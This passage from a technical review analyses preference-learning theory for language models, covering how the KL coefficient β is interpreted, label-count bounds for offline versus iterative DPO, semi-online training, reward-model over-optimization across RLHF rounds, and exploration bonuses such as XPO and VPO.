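A sweep over β is hard to interpret because the same β can lead to very different policies, depending on the scale of the reward. The theory's solution depends only on the ratio of reward to β. In Xiong and colleagues' main experiment, the hybrid policy's gold reward rose by 2.67 at β = 0.1. If the gold rewards span a range of 2.67 and we rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, the equivalent β is 0.037. The limit on the density ratio is then about 4 × 10¹¹, whereas it would be about 22,000 if the rewards had been between 0 and 1 at β = 0.1.

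At the same β, PPO and DPO can end at different KL divergences from the reference policy, because only PPO's penalty applies to the policy's own responses. In Song and colleagues' larger model, even DPO and HyPO differed at β = 0.05, with a final KL divergence of 69 nats for DPO and 49 for HyPO.

Under the objective's exact solution, the KL divergence can't exceed the gain in average reward divided by β. A KL divergence of 69 nats at β = 0.05 would therefore require a gain of at least 3.45. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with that much more reward wins 97% of comparisons. HyPO's policy scored higher than DPO's with a smaller KL divergence, so by the reward model's scores, DPO's policy does worse on the objective at every positive β.

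Depending on the optimizer, a policy trained with a weaker nominal KL penalty can move less than one trained with a stronger penalty if training stops early. Suppose 73% of judges prefer the first of two responses, and plain gradient descent directly adjusts the difference between the responses' log-ratios. DPO's loss is lowest at a difference of 1 when β = 1 and at 10 when β = 0.1. But its initial gradient is proportional to β, so when the run at β = 1 has reached a difference of 0.20, the run at β = 0.1 has reached only 0.02.

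With IPO, the initial gradient is proportional to 1/β, so lowering β speeds up the first updates. Optimizers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, remove much of this difference in both methods. Policies trained with different β then start out at similar speeds, and β has little effect until one of them approaches its optimum. The learning rate and stopping time can therefore determine the KL divergence as much as β does.

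The slope of the reward–KL frontier is easier to compare across runs than the β in the loss. If a policy maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence, the frontier's slope at that policy is β. A slope of 0.1 means that another nat of KL divergence would add about 0.1 to the average reward. An experimenter could therefore estimate the effective β of any run on the frontier, whatever value its loss used, and compare online and offline policies at the same slope. Where over-optimization has begun, the slope in true reward is negative, so no positive β corresponds to the policy.

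### Training without a KL penalty

Some preference-training methods, such as SimPO (Meng et al., 2024), have no KL coefficient β to compare because their loss omits the reference policy. Zhao et al. cite Meng et al.'s finding that training without this regularization can lower scores on the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K. In ordinary preference training, the KL penalty may therefore protect abilities that the preference labels don't measure.

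Reinforcement learning for reasoning has moved further from the KL-regularized objective. DAPO, an open recipe from 2025, removes the KL term because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from the initial model anyway. It computes rewards by checking final answers against known solutions, so there is no learned reward model to over-optimize. DAPO's results are informative about online training, but they don't test the theory of preference learning from uncertain rewards.

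When β is zero, the squared-error bound and the limit e^(1/β) are both infinite, so only the rates for a weak penalty still apply, and under these the gap shrinks as 1/√n. The best choice of algorithm can also change. Ji and colleagues point out that an algorithm with a very good rate under the regularized objective might not have the best rate for reward alone. Win rates and mathematics scores are closer to measures of reward alone, so a method with a better theoretical rate under the regularized objective could score lower on these benchmarks.

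Without a KL penalty, coverage still matters to an offline learner, but its effect depends on how many responses are good enough. Ji and colleagues study problems where several responses tie for best and the reference policy chooses uniformly. If K of the A possible responses are worse than the best, the gap with n observations is of order K/√(An). With 100 responses and a million observations, this formula gives 0.001 if 10 responses are worse and 0.009 if 90 are. The learner's task is easier when it has only a few bad responses to avoid.

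Even without a KL penalty, the learning rate, the number of training steps and the clipping in PPO-style methods limit the policy's KL divergence from the starting model in practice. The theorems include none of these settings. To test the theory on such runs, an experimenter would have to measure this divergence throughout training and estimate the effective β from the frontier.

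## How many rounds of new data are needed, and whether exploration helps

Two of the six predictions are that a limited number of rounds of new data should be enough, and that deliberate exploration should matter when coverage is poor. Xiong and colleagues' exploring algorithm can need hundreds of rounds. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues proved that plain iterative DPO can succeed in a few rounds without exploring, if each round collects enough labels.

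### How one round improves the next

The theorem covers policies of the form π₀(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩)/Z(x), with d known features φ and learned weights θ. Setting θ = 0 gives the reference policy π₀. The best policy's weights θ⋆ are the reward's weights divided by β, and they lie within a distance R of zero. In each round, the learner trains only on new pairs from the current policy, with exact Bradley–Terry labels.

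Kim and colleagues measure coverage by how much the features of a policy's responses vary. A policy covers π⋆ with constant C if, in every direction of feature space, the variance under π⋆ is at most C times the variance under the policy. A policy that nearly always gives the same answer has a large C, because pairs of its responses provide little information. C(r) is the largest constant among policies whose weights are within r of θ⋆. It equals 1 at r = 0 and can't exceed e^(2r).

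Suppose the current weights are within r of θ⋆. After a batch of n labels, the new weights are within r′ with high probability. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and setting β = 1/R,

r′² ≈ R² · C(r)/n.

A smaller error therefore improves coverage, which reduces the next error further. As an illustration, take R = 4 and let C(r) rise exponentially from 1 at r = 0 to 1,000 at r = 4. With 2,000 labels per round, the formula gives:

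| Round | Distance from θ⋆ before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,000 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 132 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 5.9 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0.11 |

A fifth round reduces the distance only to 0.098. By then coverage is nearly perfect, and the batch size of 2,000 labels limits further improvement because the learner discards labels from earlier rounds. With 900 labels per round, the formula gives a distance of 4.2 after the first round, which is no better than at the start. Below this batch size, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many rounds follow.

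The formula also suggests how to divide a labelling budget. Halving the distance from 4 to 2 takes 4,000 labels, and the next four halvings take about 500, 360, 610 and 1,600. Most of the labels are therefore needed early, when coverage is poor, and late, when the learner needs precision. Kim and colleagues prove that if C(r) grows somewhat faster than r², a schedule of shrinking batches followed by one large batch needs only about ln R rounds, whatever the desired accuracy.

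### The offline and on-policy bounds

For offline training, Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to every method that learns from pairs drawn from the reference policy, so a better loss can't avoid it. Their proof uses a problem with one prompt and d responses, each with its own feature. The best policy is close to uniform, but the reference policy almost never produces some of them. Estimating θ⋆ to within ε then takes on the order of C(R)/ε² labels. If another model generated the pairs, that model's coverage constant replaces the reference policy's.

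On-policy DPO needs about ln(R/ε) rounds, each with C or R²/ε² labels, whichever is larger. With C = 1,000, ε = 0.2 and R = 4, that is ln 20 ≈ 3 rounds of 1,000 labels, or about 3,000 in total, compared with about 25,000 for the offline learner. These estimates omit constants, which matter even in this rough comparison. The one-round formula predicts no progress with exactly 1,000 labels, so the table assumes 2,000.

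The suboptimality gap in the regularized objective is β times KL(π̂ ‖ π⋆), which the theorem bounds by the squared distance between the learned weights and θ⋆. At β = 1/4, a distance of 0.2 means a gap of at most 0.01.

Kim and colleagues call the separation exponential, but that describes only the factor that multiplies C, which is 1/ε² offline and ln(R/ε) on-policy. The total number of labels eventually grows as 1/ε² for both. At ε = 0.02, the offline learner needs 2.5 million labels and the on-policy learner needs about 212,000, so the ratio has risen only from 8 to 12. With shrinking batches, the on-policy total could be near 41,000, a ratio of about 61. The on-policy advantage levels off around C/R², so its maximum size depends on coverage.

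The upper bound also needs more assumptions than the lower bound. The policy class must contain π⋆, the learner must minimize each loss exactly, and the best policy's responses must vary by at least λ in every feature direction. C(r) must also grow without long flat stretches. The lower bound only requires that one hard problem exists, and summarization or chat may not resemble that problem.

As with the earlier bounds, the required batch sizes are far too large to use. For ordinary distances, the full theorem multiplies the batch size by 52 · e^(4βR) · d/λ. With ten features, βR = 1 and λ = 1/10, this factor is about 280,000, so a coverage constant of 1,000 would require at least 280 million labels per round.

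The threshold also depends on β, because R grows as 1/β. If the reward's weight vector has length 1, the general upper bound on C, e^(2R), is about 3,000 at β = 0.25 and 485 million at β = 0.1. C can be much lower when many responses share features, but a small β can still make the required first batch too large to collect.

Kim and colleagues avoid this threshold with a second method that takes only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed mixture of prompts and responses, chosen before training so that the comparisons are informative in every feature direction. Each round needs about dR²/ε² labels, with no coverage constant. But finding the mixture requires optimizing over the features of every possible response to every prompt, which is infeasible for a language model.

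### Does iterative DPO improve at the predicted rate?

The same paper tests on-policy DPO on two tasks. For Reddit summaries, the policy is Pythia-1.4B, and a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia reward model labels the pairs. On-policy DPO runs for five rounds at β = 0.1, while the offline baseline makes five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO improved quickly, while offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after its first pass. Both reward scores and win rates judged by GPT-5-mini showed this pattern.

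Both arms trained for the same number of passes, but the on-policy arm used five times as many labelled pairs. The theorem compares learners with equal numbers of labels, so testing it would require an offline arm with five batches of pairs from the reference policy.

The chat experiment used LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, with prompts from UltraFeedback and labels from an 8-billion-parameter reward model called ArmoRM. DPO used β = 0.05. Kim and colleagues also tested methods that fit the policy to the reward model's scores or probabilities instead of to binary labels. REBEL fits differences in reward and resets the reference to the previous policy in every round. RDRC, their modification of REBEL, subtracts the reward that the policy has already absorbed. PDFR fits preference probabilities and keeps the original reference. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2,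 where the initial model scored 31.97:

| Method | Offline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.26 | 39.83 | 43.16 | 45.44 | – | – |
| PDFR | 36.45 | 37.89 | 41.38 | 43.99 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.85 | 40.84 | 43.02 | 43.81 | 43.63 | 42.90 |
| RDRC | – | 39.02 | 42.16 | 42.67 | 43.90 | 44.07 |

(The offline scores are after three passes for DPO and PDFR and five for REBEL.)

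All three methods tested both offline and on-policy had higher final scores on-policy, so the predicted ranking holds on this benchmark, but it doesn't hold on all the others. Offline DPO scored 65.6 on ARC's science questions and 57.2 on TruthfulQA, compared with 64.5 and 55.5 for the third on-policy round.

The exponential convergence rate is harder to confirm. On-policy DPO gained 7.9 points in its first round, 3.3 in its second and 2.3 in its third. If the distance to a final score shrank by a constant factor each round, the gains would shrink by the same factor. But the second gain is 42% of the first, and the third is 68% of the second. Extrapolating from these two ratios gives final scores of about 47 and 50. Three gains can't establish exponential convergence, and most training methods bring diminishing gains anyway. The experiment also measures win rate, which is not the distance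 that the theorem bounds.

Varying the batch size, meaning the number of labels per round, would be a more distinctive test of the theory. Extra rounds should bring little improvement when the batch size is below the threshold, and a few rounds should be enough when it is above. Kim and colleagues did not vary the batch size on either task.

A second theorem in the paper predicts that learning from reward scores has an error of order 1/n, compared with 1/√n for DPO, until the reward model's own error dominates. Yet DPO scored higher than PDFR and RDRC in each of the first three rounds. The way the experiment labelled its pairs may explain this. The predicted advantage comes from removing the randomness of Bradley–Terry labels, but DPO's labels had no such randomness if the response with the higher reward score always won the comparison.

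### How old the training responses can be

Rounds can be much shorter than in Kim and colleagues' experiments. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies how many updates the policy makes before its new weights are sent to the copy that generates responses. Online training refreshes that copy after every update, offline training never does, and the paper calls everything in between semi-online.

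They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks. On mathematics problems, a program checked each final answer against the correct one to produce the labels. On chat prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, an 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked the responses. The comparison also includes GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each response against the average of a group.

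| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | no refresh | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
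| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, responses from a policy up to 100 updates old worked as well as fresh ones. Refreshing that policy every 10 updates brought nearly the full gain over offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but only about 40% of the gain on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues found training on the chat task too unstable with 100 updates between refreshes.

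This result is not a good test of the prediction that a few rounds suffice, because even the semi-online runs had many. The chat training lasted up to 1,500 updates, so refreshing every 10 updates allows up to 150 rounds. Comparing runs with 3, 10 and 30 rounds would test the theory better.

These rounds also differ from the theorem's. The chat run cycled through 1,000 prompts about every 32 updates, so each update used roughly 31 prompts, far fewer than any plausible coverage threshold. Online DPO still succeeded, presumably because each small update starts from the previous policy and keeps most of what it has learned. Kim and colleagues' learner solves a new optimization problem on each batch and has to learn everything from that batch.

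Like Xiong and colleagues, Kim and colleagues recommend keeping the original reference in every round. But on mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found that updating the generating copy of the model but not the reference made responses more likely to become very short, with lower validation rewards. A fixed reference gives the right target in theory, but it can make this kind of training less stable.

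Tolerance for old responses is useful in practice because generation is slow, and a few long answers can hold up a whole batch. Noukhovitch and colleagues' *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024) addresses this by generating responses while updating the policy, so the policy trains on samples from a slightly earlier version of itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an overview of the field, notes that recent results with language models therefore tend to fall slightly outside what the theoretical proofs cover.

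The effect of reusing responses from older policies depends on the loss. DPO compares two responses and can use them regardless of which policy produced them. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO estimate an average over the current policy's responses, so they have to weight each older response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. As the policies diverge, a few weights can dominate. If 99 of 100 responses have a weight of 0.1 and one has a weight of 50, the batch is only as informative as 1.4 equally weighted responses.

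In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that this effective sample size reliably predicts increases in the variance of the updates. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and kept training stable with responses up to 128 updates old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method designed for old samples matched or exceeded GRPO on competition mathematics and programming. Both papers study tasks such as mathematics instead of learned human preferences, so they don't test whether a reward model stays accurate as the policy changes.

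### When more rounds stop helping

Fresh labels should also correct a proxy reward model that the policy has begun to exploit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds of PPO. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which was small for 2025. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs for 1,000 instructions. The proxy had 70 or 160 million parameters. Most conditions had eight random seeds.

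The KL coefficient was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats lowered the reward by only 0.02 and the policies could move very far. In the first round, their gold rewards fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold rewards of policies that started from the original fine-tuned model stayed positive even at high KL divergences. The proxy's scores had also moved closer to the gold model's.

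One condition, which comes close to an equal-label test, trained each new proxy only on the latest round's labels and restarted the policy from the fine-tuned model. The first and fourth proxies therefore learned from the same number of labels, but the fourth proxy's labels were on responses from a trained policy. The policy optimized against the fourth proxy avoided the collapse at high KL divergence. This is good evidence that labels on the current policy's responses are more useful than labels on the reference policy's, although the condition had only four seeds and the earlier rounds' labels had shaped the policy that generated the new responses.

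Keeping all the labels worked better still, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Most of that gain seems to come from the larger dataset, because a sample from all rounds that was the same size as the newest batch did only slightly better than the newest batch alone. When labels are expensive, discarding old ones, as Kim and colleagues' learner does, looks wasteful. Wolf and colleagues did not include an offline proxy trained on four rounds' worth of labels from the original model, which would have shown how much of the total gain comes from having more labels.

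Their gains diminished after three rounds for most methods, and some over-optimization remained after four. Policies that continued from the previous round did worse than those that restarted. After over-optimizing in the second round, the continued policies averaged a gold reward of zero or less in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which means the policy had settled on a narrow range of responses. There is then little variety for a better proxy to score.

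Coverage can thus also get worse from one round to the next. If a bad batch moves the policy towards narrow, poor responses, the policy's next samples are less informative than before. Kim and colleagues' theorem rules this out by assuming large batches, exact labels and a policy that minimizes the DPO loss from scratch.

REBEL's decline after its third round, from 43.81 to 42.90, is weaker evidence of a reversal. Lanchantin and colleagues report standard errors of at least one point on the same benchmark, so the drop could be noise. Kim and colleagues predicted a decline because REBEL resets the reference each round, but their REBEL run also started at β = 10⁻⁶ and raised β in later rounds. With exact optimization at 10⁻⁶, a reward difference of 0.01 would change the log-ratio by 10,000, and the policy would have collapsed in the first round. The later drop therefore can't be attributed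 to resetting the reference alone.

Chat scores can also improve while other abilities get worse. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO on WildChat alone raised chat scores but lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. They did not report the same test for offline DPO, so the loss may come from the reward model and prompts more than from online training.

### A bonus for unfamiliar responses

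Iterative DPO can learn about an unfamiliar response only by generating it or something similar. Suppose the reference policy gives the one good answer to a prompt once in 100,000 tries. A first round of 10,000 pairs for that prompt has an 82% chance of missing the answer, and if it does, none of the labels will train the model to make that answer more likely.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) proves that online DPO can fail in this way. In its two-response example, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces still has a gap of at least 1/8 after ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds of one pair each. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 but only 6 at β = 0.05. This lower bound is no obstacle for most of the experiments with β between 0.05 and 0.1. But a larger reward scale has the same effect as a smaller β, so the nominal β values may understate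 the difficulty.

Their method, XPO, changes one line of online DPO. Each pair contains a response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and the learner minimizes

DPO loss + α · (sum of log π(ỹ|x) over the reference policy's responses ỹ).

The added term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy usually gives, as far as the labels allow. This raises the probability of other responses, which the policy then generates for labelling.

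This is a form of optimism, the opposite of the pessimism that Xiong and colleagues use offline. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows why. If π̂ is the best policy for an estimated reward r̂, then r̂ − β log(π̂/π₀) is the same for every response to a prompt, and its average over prompts is the highest objective any policy could reach if r̂ were correct. Since comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, we can set the reference policy's average reward to zero. The highest objective is then −β times the average of log(π̂/π₀) over the reference policy's responses. Lowering the log-probabilities that π̂ gives these responses therefore selects, among reward estimates that fit the labels about equally well, the one with the highest achievable objective.

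Suppose the reference policy gives A 99.99% of the time and C 0.01% of the time, β = 0.1, and A's reward is 0. No label involves C, so rewards of 0 and 1 for C fit the labels equally well. If C's reward is 0, the maximum objective is 0. If it is 1, the maximum is about 0.12 and the best policy gives C 69% of the time. The bonus favours the estimate of 1, so the policy tries C. If C is good, the learner has found the best response. If not, the next labels will lower C's estimated reward.

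A language model has many untried responses, and most are nonsense. XPO's guarantee therefore depends on coverability, which measures how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover every policy in the class. The number of labels in the guarantee is proportional to the coverability constant divided by ε². For two responses, the constant is at most 2, however rare one of them is under the reference policy. If the class has a policy for each of a million unrelated responses, the constant is a million, and exploration means trying them all. The bonus is useful when experience with some responses helps to predict the value of others.

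Cen and colleagues' method, VPO, adds nearly the same term but draws both responses from the current policy. It also allows distributions other than the reference policy in the bonus. Its guarantee contains a factor of exp(2B + B/β), where B limits the length of the reward weights. At B = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 163,000. Xie and colleagues point out this exponential dependence, which their own bound avoids. They also warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent exploration at small β, even when the reference policy has good coverage.

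### Measured gains from exploration

Xie and colleagues focus on theory, so the more direct evidence comes from VPO. Cen and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XXS, a small 2023 model, on Reddit summaries and used PaLM 2-XS to label new pairs. With a weak bonus, VPO won 44.7% of direct comparisons with online DPO and lost 41.0%. With a bonus ten times as strong, it won 45.0% and lost 40.7%. The rest were ties.

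A lead of about four points is small. With 1,000 test prompts, its standard error would be around 2.9 points before counting variation between training runs. VPO's win rate against the initial model also fluctuated more than online DPO's during training, especially with the stronger bonus. Cen and colleagues suggest that the bonus makes the collected data more varied, which delays learning at first and helps later. The initial model may already have given good summaries fairly often, in which case rewarding rare responses would help little.

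In their second experiment, Cen and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Zephyr-7B model with one round of DPO and three of VPO, using the small preference model PairRM for new labels. The final policy scored 22.5 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, up from about 8.0, and beat the DPO result they took from an earlier paper. The 14.5-point improvement includes whatever ordinary preference training would have achieved, so it doesn't measure the gain from exploration alone. Sun and colleagues' Zephyr model reached about 33 after one round of offline DPO and one of plain on-policy DPO, also with PairRM labels. The two papers' settings differ too much for a close comparison, but the training recipe evidently mattered more than the exploration bonus.

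VPO may contribute most to offline training. Reversing the sign of its bonus makes the method pessimistic without an explicit estimate of uncertainty. Cen and colleagues tested this version on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, using Flan-T5-XL and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. DPO's accuracy declined as training continued, while VPO's held steady. Experiments that use standard DPO as the offline baseline may therefore overstate the advantage of online training.

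*Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) tested a bonus similar to VPO's but proved no theorem on the number of labels. Kim and colleagues count Shi and colleagues' work on samplers for online DPO among the many proposals that add exploration or otherwise change how the learner collects data. They object to this line of work as a whole, saying that its objectives are often impractical and don't explain why simply switching to on-policy sampling already helps so much.

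### Whether the theories conflict

Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy DPO needs no exploration, while Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail without it. Both results hold because Kim and colleagues' theorem requires a batch larger than C. When the reference policy almost never gives the best response, C is very large, and a batch of that size is large enough to contain the response by chance. Xie and colleagues' failures occur in runs too short for this to happen.

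The choice of method depends on C. If C is 1,000, a developer can afford to label more than C pairs, and ordinary sampling is enough. If C is 10 million, the developer needs exploration, a better reference policy or existing examples of good responses. Adding examples may be the cheapest option. Sun and colleagues' weak Zephyr model learned more in its first round from stronger models' responses than from its own.

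Exploration also has limits that label counts do not show. According to Kim and colleagues, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster et al., 2025) proves that, in the worst case, any learner starting from the reference policy, online or offline, needs roughly as many samples as the coverage constant. Kim and colleagues attribute the same general result to Xie and colleagues, but Xie and colleagues' proposition covers only forms of DPO, and XPO is designed to avoid the limit it describes.

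XPO's guarantee is compatible with Foster and colleagues' limit if that limit concerns computation, as their paper's subtitle, *The Computational Role of the Base Model in Exploration*, indicates. A learner could need few labels and still have to generate a huge number of responses to find one worth labelling. XPO's analysis avoids that search by assuming that the learner can minimize XPO's loss exactly. But the bonus makes the loss non-convex even for simple policies, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimization to get harder as β approaches zero, when exploration should matter most.

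The published comparisons don't cover that regime. A suitable test would use prompts that the reference policy answers well less than once in 10,000 tries, and would give plain iterative DPO and the version with a bonus the same number of labels. It should also count every response each method generates, because a method that saves labels by sampling a million candidates has only replaced labeling with computation.
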